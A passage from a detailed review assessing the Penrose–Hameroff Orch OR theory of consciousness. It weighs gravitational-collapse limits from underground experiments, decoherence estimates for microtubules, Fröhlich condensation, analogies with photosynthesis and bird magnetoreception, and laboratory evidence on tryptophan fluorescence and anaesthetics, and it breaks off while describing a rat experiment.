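In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, Diósi, Curceanu and two colleagues worked out what the Gran Sasso limit would mean for Orch OR. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) describes two cases, both for a conscious moment of 25 milliseconds. If the nuclei in a tubulin are displaced by about their own width, as Hameroff and Penrose suppose, collapse requires about 10²³ tubulins, but a whole brain has only about 10²⁰. If the displacement is instead about 3 nanometres, similar to the size of the protein, collapse requires only 10¹² tubulins, the number in a thousand neurons.

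The enormous number in the first case comes from smearing the mass. Suppose that each nucleus of mass m has a bell-shaped mass distribution of width R0, and that its two positions are a distance d apart. Apart from the disputed factor of 8π, the formula that Figurato and colleagues use then becomes, for one nucleus,

E_G = Gm² [1/(√π R0) − erf(d/2R0)/d]

where erf is the error function, which rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows. When d is much larger than R0, the second term is negligible and E_G no longer depends on the distance. When d is much smaller than R0, the two smeared nuclei overlap almost completely, so their mass distributions nearly cancel. What remains is

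E_G ≈ Gm²d² / (12√π R0³)

Hameroff and Penrose estimated the energy as Gm²/a, where a is the nuclear radius of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ m. If d equals a, smearing reduces this energy by a factor of about 21 × (R0/a)³. The Gran Sasso limit on R0 is about 22,000 times a, and the cube of that is about 10¹³. Donadi and colleagues use the stronger version of the equation, which multiplies the energy by 8π, or about 25, and so nearly cancels the factor of 21. Hameroff and Penrose's original count, about 4 × 10¹⁰ tubulins before rounding, therefore rises to about 4 × 10²³, which is more than 4,000 brains contain. McQueen quotes the same figure from the 2022 analysis.

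For small displacements, E_G depends on the strength divided by R0³, exactly as the radiation does. A limit on the radiation therefore also limits how quickly a small displacement can collapse, whichever version of the equation one uses.

At the XENONnT limit, the formula for a single nucleus would raise the requirement to about 5 × 10²⁷ tubulins, but it is no longer reliable. An R0 of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m is about three times the distance between bonded carbon atoms, so the smeared nuclei overlap their neighbours. E_G must then include contributions from every pair of nuclei, which increase it if neighbours move together and reduce it if they move in opposite directions. At the density of protein, perfectly coordinated movement would multiply E_G by roughly 300, but the brain would still need about 2 × 10²⁵ tubulins, about 200,000 times as many as it has.

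The case with larger displacements is less promising for Orch OR than it looks, because each tubulin is locked into the wall of a microtubule. Hameroff and Penrose have already abandoned the idea that tubulins change shape in ways that move parts of them by 0.2 nanometres, and this case requires a displacement of 3 nanometres, fifteen times larger. It also requires about a million times more mass in superposition than the 10⁻¹⁶ kg given by Physics World, since 10¹² tubulins would weigh about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ kg.

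### Whether the result applies to Penrose

McQueen agrees that the 2022 analysis refutes a variant of Orch OR, but replies that nobody ever advocated that variant. It combines Hameroff and Penrose's microtubules with Diósi's equation, whereas Penrose expects a collapse that settles the past as well as the future and does not jolt anything, so it produces no radiation. Hameroff also replied in a comment, *'Smear campaign' at the crossroad of consciousness and spacetime geometry* (2023). Curceanu herself accepted the distinction when the analysis came out, explaining in an FQxI press release, *Collapsing a leading theory for the quantum origin of consciousness* (2022), that Penrose's original model predicts no radiation and therefore remains open.

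The experimenters had not always been so careful. In their first report, Donadi and colleagues wrote that Penrose's proposal, "in the present formulation, is ruled out". In 2026, Curceanu and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on that first report, set out more exactly what the searches exclude:

- They exclude Diósi's equation with white noise if R0 is below the experimental limit. This covers the version in which R0 is the natural spread of the nuclei.
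- They do not exclude the same equation with a larger R0, or equations with other kinds of noise or with friction.
- They do not exclude the lifetime formula τ = ħ/E_G, which "was not tested at all".

Some later discussions wrongly reduced the result to the claim that gravity-related collapse has been ruled out. The review *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* says the experiment refutes Diósi's prediction but leaves Penrose's model plausible. This overstates the case against Diósi, whose equation is still consistent with the experiment if R0 is larger.

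The 2026 account is the right one, but it still constrains Penrose's theory. Diósi's equation follows from the lifetime formula if collapses happen at random times, as Penrose has assumed. His only way to avoid predicting the radiation is the collapse that settles the past. The experiments therefore do not refute his theory, but they make it depend on an idea that has no equations yet.

McQueen suggests that Orch OR could also adopt a different theory of collapse. One candidate is continuous spontaneous localisation (CSL), whose noise might depend on gravity. Another is a newer proposal by Diósi in which collapse drags the surrounding spacetime with it, so energy is conserved. Since McQueen wrote, Aprile and colleagues have excluded the values originally suggested for CSL's two constants, at least for white noise. Changing the theory of collapse would also require recalculating the number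 of tubulins, because the present number comes from the gravitational formula.

Orch OR faces a more serious difficulty that does not depend on radiation. Penrose's own approach also spreads out the mass of each nucleus. If the spread is the one measured in cold germanium, the version of Orch OR based on electric dipoles already needs more than three times as many tubulins as a brain contains. Nuclei in warm protein are lighter than germanium nuclei and move more, so their spread should be larger still. McQueen's reply works against objections based on Diósi's equation, but not against this calculation. To keep the original tubulin count, Hameroff and Penrose have to justify using the radius of a bare nucleus.

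Changing the length of a conscious moment would not help the theory much either. McQueen notes that the theory now allows a range of values instead of only 25 milliseconds. But the number of tubulins required is inversely proportional to the lifetime, so even a moment of half a second would reduce it only twentyfold. Under the Gran Sasso limit, a moment that long would still require about 200 brains' worth of tubulins.

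### Holding a heavy object in two places

Only a direct test can show whether the lifetime formula is correct. An experimenter would have to put an object into a superposition of two positions, shield it from its surroundings, and see whether interference between the positions disappears after about ħ/E_G.

Penrose and three colleagues proposed a test of gravitational collapse in 2003. A single photon would travel along two paths at once and push a tiny mirror on one of them, putting the mirror in two positions at once. For a mirror of about 10⁻¹² kg, Donadi and colleagues calculate that this state would last 2 to 13 milliseconds. *Seven non-standard models coupling quantum matter and gravity* (2022) gives a similar range for the same mass. Nobody has yet kept a mirror isolated for that long.

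Existing superpositions are too light, too small or too brief to test gravitational collapse. Physicists have separated the two positions of a rubidium atom by half a metre, but the atom weighs only 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ kg. They have also put molecules of about 2,000 atoms into superpositions of paths hundreds of nanometres apart. Even assuming bare nuclei, which gives the fastest collapse, such a superposition would take more than a century to collapse. A vibration shared by about 10¹⁶ carbon atoms in diamond involved enough mass but lasted only about 10⁻¹² seconds. Under the same assumption, collapse would take roughly a billion times longer.

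Small vibrating devices may be able to test gravitational collapse. *Can the displacemon device test objective collapse models?* (2021) analyses a proposed device with a vibrating aluminium beam. In one design, gravity would end a superposition in about 18 milliseconds, or 25 vibrations. In a larger one, collapse would take less than one vibration, so a superposition that survived half a vibration would contradict the prediction. Either device would have to keep ordinary decoherence slower than collapse.

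*Probing the quantum motion of a macroscopic mechanical oscillator* (2025) estimates that in some existing devices, which vibrate billions of times a second, heat destroys a superposition at least a million times faster than gravity would. In oscillators that lose less energy, gravity could act faster than heat. But these estimates, like those for the aluminium beam, assume that the mass is concentrated within the bare size of the nuclei. If it is more spread out, collapse could take thousands of times longer, which would make the tests harder.

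Larger separations would avoid this uncertainty. Figurato and colleagues find that when a large enough object is in two places farther apart than its own width, the lifetime of the superposition hardly depends on R0 over a wide range of values. For a cube of stacked carbon sheets 10 micrometres across, they calculate a lifetime of about 0.06 microseconds, or roughly 1.5 microseconds with Diósi's version of the equation. A superposition that clearly lasted longer than both figures would count against the formula itself, not just one choice of R0. The experiment would be difficult because the cube has about 10¹⁴ atoms and its two positions would have to be 40 micrometres apart.

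Quandt-Wiese, developing an idea by James Tagg and colleagues, proposes a test that decoherence would supposedly not disturb. A photon detector controls a small actuator that either moves a mirror or leaves it in place, and other photons then probe the mirror. While the mirror is in a superposition, these photons should arrive at a rate between those expected for its two positions. When the superposition collapses, the rate should switch to one of those two values.

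The problem is the assumption that detecting a probe photon does not affect the mirror's superposition. In ordinary quantum mechanics, what happens to the photon is correlated with the mirror's position. In runs where the mirror is later found to have moved, photons should therefore arrive from the start at the rate for a moved mirror. An intermediate rate would contradict standard quantum mechanics even without gravity, so the test is unlikely to replace direct measurements of interference.

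### What the outcomes would mean for Orch OR

A negative result would be easier to interpret than a positive one. If interference persists well beyond the predicted lifetime, the prediction is wrong, however much decoherence is present. If interference fades, the cause could be gravity, stray heat or a form of collapse unrelated to gravity, so an experimenter would still have to show that the lifetime depends on E_G as predicted.

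The first direct tests of gravitational collapse will probably address the version that matters most to Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose based their original count of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins on bare nuclei, which give the fastest collapse and are therefore the easiest case to test. If an aluminium beam stayed in superposition much longer than this version allows, the count would lose its basis. Slower forms of gravitational collapse would remain possible, so Penrose could keep his view of quantum mechanics, but Orch OR would lose its account of how a brain reaches the threshold for collapse.

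Even a positive result could count against Orch OR. If collapse happened at the rate expected for nuclei spread over 5 × 10⁻¹² m or more, Penrose would have been right that gravity causes collapse, but femtometre displacements in microtubules would be far too small to produce a conscious moment. Only collapse at close to the rate for bare nuclei would support Orch OR in its present form. Even then, the brain would have to keep some 10¹⁰ tubulins in a common quantum state for 25 milliseconds at body temperature.

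## How long a quantum state could last in a living neuron

Gravity can end a superposition in a microtubule only if the surroundings have not already destroyed it. In the original version of Orch OR, the superposition has to last 25 milliseconds, and in the fastest later version about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Published estimates of how long it could last range from 10⁻¹⁵ seconds to a tenth of a second because physicists make different assumptions about what is in superposition and how close the nearest ion can come.

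### Tegmark's calculation

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known estimates in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999). He considered a neuron that is both firing and resting, and an electrical disturbance that is in two places at once along a microtubule.

When a neuron fires, sodium ions enter its axon through the membrane. Tegmark calculates that about a million ions cross in an axon 10 centimetres long and 10 micrometres wide, with a thousandth of its surface uninsulated. A superposition of firing and resting therefore puts about a million ions on both sides of the membrane at once, in positions about 10 nanometres apart.

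Other ions and water molecules constantly hit these ions. At body temperature the particles that hit them have a quantum wavelength of about 0.03 nanometres, and one collision is enough to fix an ion's position to about that precision. A single collision with any of the million ions therefore ends the superposition of the whole neuron. On average this takes

τ ≈ 1/(N n σ v)

where N is the number of ions in superposition, n the density of the particles that might hit them, σ the target area that each ion presents and v the typical speed. Collisions with other ions and collisions with water both give about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Even without a collision, the electrical force on the nearest ion would end the superposition in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

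Dividing by the number of ions is correct, because a record of any one ion's position also shows whether the neuron has fired, although *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics*, which defends a different quantum theory of the brain, calls the division strange. A better objection is that the formula treats collisions as instantaneous, when they last far longer than 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, replaces these with forces that persist for a short time τ_c. Coherence then falls slowly at first, and the lifetime becomes the square root of the product of τ_c and Tegmark's value. If τ_c is 10⁻¹³ seconds, the upper end of Dewan's range for the fluid in a cell, the neuron's superposition lasts about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, which is 3,000 times longer than Tegmark's figure but still far too short to matter.

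For the microtubule, Tegmark used a model in which a kink, a boundary between two regions of opposite electrical polarisation, travels along the tube. The kink carries about 940 elementary charges, and he supposed that its two positions were at least the width of the tube, 24 nanometres, apart. To be cautious, he ignored collisions with water and counted only the force on the nearest ion. That force depends on where the kink is, so the ion gains a different momentum in each alternative. Once the difference exceeds the ion's random thermal momentum, √(mkT), the ion carries a clear record of the kink's position. This takes

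τ ≈ 4πε₀ a³ √(mkT) / (N q² s)

where m is the ion's mass, T the temperature, k Boltzmann's constant, a the distance from the kink to the ion, N the number of elementary charges q in the kink, and s the separation between its two positions. The result is about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds and 100,000 times shorter than 10⁻⁸ seconds.

Dewan suggests that persistent forces might extend this time too, but the correction does not apply to Tegmark's formula for the microtubule, which already has coherence falling slowly at first, in proportion to t².

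### The reply from Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accept the result for neurons, since Orch OR does not need a neuron to be firing and resting at once. They object that the theory doesn't involve Tegmark's kink either, and they change three things in his calculation for microtubules:

- **Separation.** Orch OR needs atomic nuclei to be displaced by only about a femtometre, so they make s about ten million times smaller.
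- **Charge.** Ions in the cell gather around any exposed charge and largely cancel its field beyond 0.6 to 1 nanometre. They therefore replace the kink's charge with tubulin's electric dipole moment p, which measures how far its positive and negative charges are separated.
- **Surroundings.** Water weakens electrical forces, so they include a dielectric constant ε of 10. The value for pure water is about 80.

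Apart from a factor that depends on the angles, the formula becomes

τ ≈ 4πε₀ε a⁴ √(mkT) / (3qps)

and gives 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. That would be enough for a collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds, but it is at least 250 times too short for one in 25 milliseconds. Some later accounts garble this exchange. Ma and Wang, for example, write that Tegmark assumed a separation of 10⁻¹⁸ metres and that the correction gave 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

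Most of the increase comes from the smaller separation, which is hard to justify. In the version of Orch OR current at the time, each half of the tubulin protein moved by about 0.2 nanometres when the protein changed shape, and with that separation the same formula gives only 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ seconds. In the later version, the nuclei move by only femtometres, but they move because an electron shifts by a nanometre, and nearby ions respond to the electron. With the distance and dielectric constant that Hagan and colleagues use, the nearest ion would carry a record of this shift after about 10⁻⁹ seconds.

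The estimate also covers only one tubulin, or at most a short piece of one microtubule. The theory needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a shared superposition, which ends if the surroundings of any one tubulin record its state. If coherence falls in proportion to t², as in Tegmark's formula, N tubulins together decohere √N times faster than one. Even if one tubulin stayed coherent for 10⁻⁴ seconds, 2 × 10¹⁰ of them would then stay coherent for less than 10⁻⁹ seconds. A collapse in 10⁻⁸ seconds requires 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, whose superposition would last less than 10⁻¹² seconds.

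Hagan and colleagues raise two objections to the derivation. One is that Tegmark's lifetimes increase with temperature, although cooling normally protects quantum states. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) also counts this as a main objection. To be cautious, Tegmark assumed that the nearest ion's position is as definite as the uncertainty principle allows, which gives the longest lifetime. This minimum uncertainty shrinks as the ion warms up, so the calculated lifetime increases. The formula does fail near absolute zero. At body temperature, however, an ion's position is usually much less definite than he assumed, so the true lifetime should be shorter.

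Their other objection is that the derivation treats the ions as stationary. This assumption is reasonable over 10⁻¹³ seconds but not over 10⁻⁵ seconds, during which an ion in water moves a long way. They are right, but their own longer figure comes from the same derivation, so it isn't reliable either.

### Ordered water, gels and ion layers

To reach the 25 milliseconds of the original theory, Hagan and colleagues propose that actin, a protein that can form a gel, encases and shields bundles of microtubules during the quantum phase. The gel then liquefies so that the result can reach the rest of the cell. Water between the gel and the tubes would be ordered, and the zone free of decoherence would extend for hundreds of nanometres. They estimate that a superposition could then last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds.

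Each part of the shield has some basis in biology, but none has been shown to protect a quantum state. The ion layer exists and weakens the average electric field farther away. But its ions move when the charges in tubulin move, so their positions carry information about tubulin's state. Tegmark likewise notes that the ions that screen a charge are also the ones that decohere it fastest.

Hagan and colleagues cite neutron experiments that found several ordered layers of water on surfaces of this kind, with several partly ordered layers beyond them. A water molecule is about 0.3 nanometres across, so even ten layers would be only 3 nanometres thick. A gel is mostly salty water, and ions can diffuse through it. Gels form quickly in neurons, but the original theory requires the gel to form and dissolve around the same microtubules about 40 times a second.

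Hagan and colleagues also compare the microtubule to a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature because a supply of energy makes up for its losses. They suggest that a microtubule could get its energy from GTP, a fuel molecule that tubulin splits. But a tubulin normally splits one GTP soon after it joins a microtubule and cannot take up another until it leaves, so a stable microtubule gets little energy from GTP.

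Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025), in *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, estimate that a quantum state could last about 10⁻⁶ seconds without a gel. They treat the inside of the tube as a cavity in which a layer of ordered water about 2 nanometres thick interacts strongly with the wall. They contrast this with another group's calculation, which treats the cell's fluid as a plasma of moving charges and gives only 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ seconds for a single tubulin. That calculation leaves out the ordered water, so the difference depends on whether the water shields the tube. *Physical Principles of Quantum Biology* (2025) quotes the shorter range as the estimate for microtubules.

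Mavromatos and colleagues are interested in waves that carry energy along a microtubule without loss, and they do not adopt Orch OR. Low energy loss doesn't imply a long-lived superposition, which Tegmark illustrates with a grain of dust in water. Each molecule that hits it carries away a tiny part of the grain's momentum but nearly all the information about its position, so the grain loses coherence long before it slows down.

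| Estimate | What is in superposition | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron, firing and resting | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Plasma model, quoted by Mavromatos and colleagues | One tubulin | 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹³ |
| Tegmark | A kink in a microtubule | 10⁻¹³ |
| Mavromatos and colleagues | A microtubule with ordered water | 10⁻⁶ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin with nuclei a femtometre apart | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
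| Hagan and colleagues, with gel | A bundle of microtubules | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Supporters of the theory also want a direct measurement of decoherence time. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes one and accepts that a time much below 10⁻¹³ seconds would effectively rule out any functional quantum role for microtubules. Orch OR would require a much longer time than that, across a very large number of tubulins together.

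### Fröhlich condensation

Earlier versions of Orch OR relied on an idea that the physicist Herbert Fröhlich published in 1968. A large molecule can vibrate in many ways, or modes, each with its own frequency. Suppose a cell keeps feeding energy into these modes while they lose energy to the surroundings and exchange it with one another. Fröhlich found that the exchange favours lower frequencies. Once the energy supply passes a threshold, nearly all the extra energy accumulates in the slowest mode.

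*Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* gives the steady state. Apart from a factor that depends on the pumping, the number of energy quanta in a mode of frequency ω_k is

n_k ∝ 1 / (exp[(ħω_k − μ)/kT] − 1)

Without pumping, μ is zero, and the formula describes ordinary thermal vibration. As pumping increases, μ approaches ħω₁, the energy of one quantum in the slowest mode. The denominator for that mode then approaches zero, so n₁ grows without limit while the other modes fill much less. The formula resembles the one for a Bose–Einstein condensate, in which very cold atoms collect in a single quantum state. This resemblance suggested that a warm protein might also have a large shared quantum state.

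Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2009), in *Weak, strong, and coherent regimes of Fröhlich condensation*, examined whether Fröhlich condensation could produce the quantum state that Orch OR required. They distinguished weak, strong and coherent condensates. In weak and strong ones, energy collects in the slowest mode but the vibration has no steady phase. Only a coherent condensate holds the energy in a single quantum state, as Orch OR required. According to Zyga (2009), in *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model*, they found that a coherent condensate could require temperatures of up to 100 million kelvin and that its coherence would last for less than one vibration. Weak condensates looked more plausible and might help explain how some enzymes work.

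Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues restated their case in *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (2013), after Hameroff and Penrose revised the theory. They say that even the incoherent effects would need parts of the system to be above 500 kelvin, hotter than boiling water, and that tubulin's change of shape is an irreversible chemical reaction, not a vibration that could serve as a qubit. In their view, these two results forced Hameroff and Penrose to drop the original qubit. London forces, one of the proposed replacements, come from fluctuations in a molecule's electrons, which don't provide the pair of states needed to store a bit. Quantum states that involve moving electrons usually last between 10 femtoseconds and 30 picoseconds, and 25 milliseconds is almost a billion times longer than the upper figure.

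Hameroff and Penrose defended the theory as scientifically justified in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014). Their qubit is a whole helical path of dipoles, not a fluctuation in one molecule. This partly meets the group's demand for a definite qubit, but not its demands for a specific way the qubits become entangled and a means of keeping them coherent long enough.

Later experiments have given Fröhlich's idea some support without making it more useful to Orch OR. AIP Publishing describes one in which terahertz radiation compressed a helix in a protein crystal for microseconds to milliseconds, thousands of times longer than heating could explain. The experimenters attributed this to Fröhlich condensation, but *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* describes such non-thermal effects as controversial. *Hamiltonian Model for Energy Condensation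 in Classical Systems* (2025) shows that the same concentration of energy can arise in a purely classical model, so finding it in a microtubule would not by itself be evidence of a quantum state.

The comparison with lasers has a similar weakness. Pumping keeps a laser's light waves in step and might do the same for a molecule's vibrations, but that is coherence within one state of vibration. Orch OR needs a superposition of two different arrangements of matter, and adding energy does not remove the records of a system's arrangement that are already in its surroundings.

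### Photosynthesis and bird navigation

Defenders of quantum theories of the brain often point out that other living things use quantum effects at ordinary temperatures. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, for example, responds to Tegmark by citing photosynthesis and the magnetic compass of birds.

In photosynthesis, pigment molecules absorb light and pass its energy from one to another. Many experiments have used the Fenna–Matthews–Olson (FMO) complex, a protein from green sulphur bacteria that holds several pigments in place. *Optimal Energy Transfer in Light-Harvesting Systems* recounts how Engel and colleagues shone laser pulses on the complex at 77 kelvin and found oscillating signals, which they took as evidence of long-lived electronic coherence, with the energy in a superposition across several pigments. They suggested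 that the energy samples many routes at once, which would explain why so little is lost. Panitchayangkoon and colleagues then reported that the coherence survived for at least 300 femtoseconds at 277 kelvin, just above the freezing point of water.

Later work overturned much of this interpretation. Vibrations of the pigments can also produce long-lived oscillating signals, and *Electronic coherence lifetimes of the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex and light harvesting complex II* cites several studies that attribute the early results to these vibrations. *Quantum coherent energy transport in the Fenna–Matthews–Olson complex at low temperature* reports an experiment that separated the effects of electronic coherence from those of vibrations by cooling the complex to 20 kelvin. The paper concludes that electronic coherence could in principle sustain energy transfer at that temperature, but fades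 rapidly with warming and is irrelevant under natural conditions.

Quantum mechanics still matters in photosynthesis. According to *Quantum biophysics of photosynthesis*, the early experiments revealed genuine quantum dynamics, and excitations spread briefly over several pigments. The dispute is over whether this coherence is useful. *Quantum coherent dynamics in allophycocyanin trimer complex* counts coherence as functional only if it lasts about as long as the energy transfer it supposedly helps, which takes from several hundred femtoseconds to picoseconds. *Quantum phase synchronization via exciton-vibrational energy dissipation sustains long-lived coherence* argues that a mixture of electronic and vibrational coherence can last long enough. Even if that is right, 10⁻⁸ seconds is 10,000 times longer than a picosecond, and 25 milliseconds is 25 billion times longer.

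A review summarised by the Hamburg research cluster CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter concludes that photosynthetic organisms use the loss of energy to the surroundings to steer the excitation to where it is needed, rather than isolating their pigments to avoid decoherence. This is a problem for the analogy with Orch OR, which requires a structure isolated from its surroundings.

Birds are a better precedent, because the quantum state lasts longer. In the leading explanation of how birds sense magnetic fields, light striking a protein in the eye moves an electron from one part of the molecule to another. This leaves a radical pair, two unpaired electrons whose spins are correlated. The Earth's magnetic field affects how the spins turn, which changes the chemical products that form. A field of 50 microtesla turns an electron's spin about 1.4 million times a second, so the spins have to stay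 coherent for roughly a microsecond to be sensitive to it.

A microsecond is longer than the fastest version of Orch OR requires. Spins can last that long in warm tissue because they interact only weakly with the charges and moving molecules around them. But flipping them moves almost no mass, as with the spin version of Orch OR's qubit, so gravity would hardly affect the superposition.

Coherence in a single molecule also can't be extended to a network of neurons just by adding molecules. The photosynthesis examples involve a few pigments held nanometres apart in one protein, and the bird's eye example involves two electrons. Orch OR needs about 10¹⁰ tubulins in different neurons to share a superposition. If each tubulin alone stayed coherent for a microsecond, the shared superposition would last only about 7 picoseconds, again assuming that coherence falls in proportion to t².

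Mavromatos and colleagues point to an apparent counterexample, an experiment that entangled two samples of caesium gas with 10¹² atoms each. It shows that large numbers of particles can share a long-lived entangled state. But the entanglement was between the samples' total spins, which hardly change if the surroundings disturb a few atoms. For gravity to collapse a superposition as Orch OR requires, the nuclei in every tubulin must have different positions in the two alternatives. The surroundings can then destroy the whole superposition by registering the state of just one tubulin.

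## Laboratory evidence from microtubules and anaesthetics

Nobody has directly measured how long a superposition lasts in a microtubule, so supporters of Orch OR rely on indirect evidence. Some of it comes from purified microtubules, which pass ultraviolet energy along in ways that only quantum mechanics fully describes. The rest comes from anaesthesia. If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics should act on them, and drugs that alter microtubules should change how well anaesthetics work. Experimenters have reported positive results of both kinds, but nearly all these results also have an ordinary explanation.

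### Electrical resonances

Since 2013, Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has reported that microtubules resonate at particular frequencies in the kilohertz, megahertz, gigahertz and terahertz ranges, with a similar pattern of peaks in each. Hameroff and Penrose based the faster collapses in the 2014 version of their theory on these frequencies. Ma and Wang describe the group's later experiments on cultured neurons, in which driving microtubules at their resonant frequencies altered the neurons' firing and produced correlated activity in several neurons at once.

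If these results hold up, they would help explain the link between microtubules and nerve impulses, which the theory leaves open. But the reports that Ma and Wang cite all come from Bandyopadhyay's group, and Ma and Wang say that independent work must still establish whether the effects are stable and reproducible. Another laboratory would also have to rule out simpler causes. Radio waves can warm tissue and induce voltages in recording electrodes, so a convincing test would compare the resonant frequencies with neighbouring ones, and ordinary neurons with neurons that have lost their microtubules.

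Even confirmed resonances need not be quantum effects, since classical objects such as wine glasses also resonate. At body temperature, heat gives a 10-megahertz vibration an average of about 650,000 quanta, so it behaves classically in practice. Thermal energy exceeds the energy of a single quantum at every frequency below about 6 terahertz, a range that includes all the megahertz oscillations that Hameroff and Penrose use to explain brain rhythms.

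### Ultraviolet light in purified microtubules

The best optical evidence involves tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it as fluorescence. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans. Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, investigated how far energy travels among them. They made microtubules from pig-brain tubulin, some of which carried a dye that takes energy from excited tryptophans nearby. The more dye a microtubule contained, the sooner its fluorescence faded. From this they calculated that the energy spreads over about 6.6 nanometres, compared with 4 nanometres in unassembled tubulin.

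The distance is a little less than the length of one tubulin, but still more than the standard theory predicts. In that theory, energy hops at random between molecules that act like antennas, and a simulation based on it gave only 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang take the difference as a sign that the energy moves coherently, as a quantum wave. Kalra and colleagues also offer a plainer explanation, that some of the molecules are too close together for the theory's approximations to work. They describe their own figure as reliable only to an order of magnitude.

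Kalra and colleagues then added anaesthetics. Isoflurane, a common inhaled anaesthetic, reduced the distance the energy travelled to 5.8 nanometres, and etomidate, an injected one, reduced it to 5.6. Hameroff and Penrose, who co-wrote the paper, would expect this effect if anaesthetics work by damping quantum activity in microtubules. But picrotoxin, a drug that causes convulsions, also reduced the energy transfer, so the effect doesn't distinguish drugs that remove consciousness from drugs that overexcite the brain. In simulations, both anaesthetics bound weakly to 16 places on tubulin, with no preferred site. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the drugs simply change how well the surrounding material screens the electrical forces between tryptophans, and they think living things are unlikely to use this energy transfer.

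In *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024) looked for superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster than any one of them would alone. They simulated a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organise cell division, and found that its brightest state would emit up to about 4,000 times faster than a single tryptophan. Random differences between the tryptophans' energies, comparable to the thermal energy at room temperature, reduced the speed-up to about 20 times.

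Structures that large were too difficult to measure. Babcock and colleagues instead measured the quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample emits again, for three simpler solutions:

| Sample | Yield with light of 280 nm | Yield with light of 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Free tryptophan | 12.4 ± 1.1% | 11.4 ± 1.1% |
| Tubulin | 10.6 ± 0.6% | 10.9 ± 1.3% |
| Microtubules | 17.6 ± 2.1% | 14.7 ± 1.6% |

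Microtubules emit a larger share of the light they absorb than loose tubulin does, as expected from superradiance. The increase is clearer at 280 nanometres, but other amino acids absorb about half of the light there, so the figures include a correction for them. At 295 nanometres tryptophan accounts for almost all the absorption, and the increase is slightly less than twice the combined uncertainty. The microtubule solution also scattered so much light that Babcock and colleagues could only set upper and lower limits for its yield, and the table gives their averages.

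A higher yield can have two causes, because

yield = Γ / (Γ + Γ_nr)

where Γ is the rate at which the molecules emit light and Γ_nr is the rate at which they lose energy in other ways. Superradiance increases Γ. But assembly into a tube might instead decrease Γ_nr, for example by shielding tryptophans from water. The fluorescence would fade sooner in the first case and later in the second, but Babcock and colleagues did not measure how long it lasted. They consider the second case unlikely because tubulin has a lower yield than free tryptophan, which suggests that a protein environment speeds up the losses. That is a reasonable inference about single tubulins, but the surroundings of a tryptophan could change again when tubulins lock together. Even if superradiance accounts for the entire increase from 10.6% to 17.6%, the average emission rate has to rise by a factor of only about 1.8.

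This is also a fairly mild quantum effect, because when the tryptophans share a single excitation, they have the same collective emission rates as a set of coupled classical antennas.

The same calculations predict dark, or subradiant, states, in which the emissions of different tryptophans cancel out. Some would last tens of seconds if nothing else drained their energy. These states might contribute to delayed luminescence, a faint glow that continues long after a flash of light. But triplet states are a familiar cause of slow glows too. Excited tryptophan in proteins can enter a triplet state, from which it emits slowly because an electron's spin has to flip. A long glow is therefore not evidence of a long-lived superposition.

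*Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks* (Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock, 2026) models how bright and dark states evolve among the eight tryptophans of one tubulin. In the brightest state, most of the coherence between tryptophans disappeared within about a nanosecond. In the darkest, entanglement persisted throughout the 80-nanosecond simulation. However, the model lets energy leave only as light. According to Babcock and colleagues' measurements, a tryptophan in water loses its energy in other ways about seven times as often as it emits a photon, and a dark state doesn't reduce those losses. The long lifetimes are therefore probably overestimates.

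It is also unclear what would excite the tryptophans inside a brain. A photon at 280 nanometres carries more than 160 times the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, so heat cannot supply it, and sunlight does not get through the skull. Cells give off extremely faint light as a by-product of metabolism, but Babcock and colleagues say its connection with tryptophan networks is far from clear. Gassab and colleagues do not assume that neurons use ultraviolet excitations to compute.

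### Microtubule drugs in rats and mice

A rodent on its back normally turns over at once, and researchers treat the loss of this righting reflex as a sign that an anaesthetic has made the animal unconscious. Khan, Huang and colleagues tested whether epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules and reaches the brain, would delay this loss (*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, 2024). They exposed eight male rats to 4% isoflurane in several sessions, injected them with the drug, then repeated the sessions every two days for up to about three weeks. The people who timed the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

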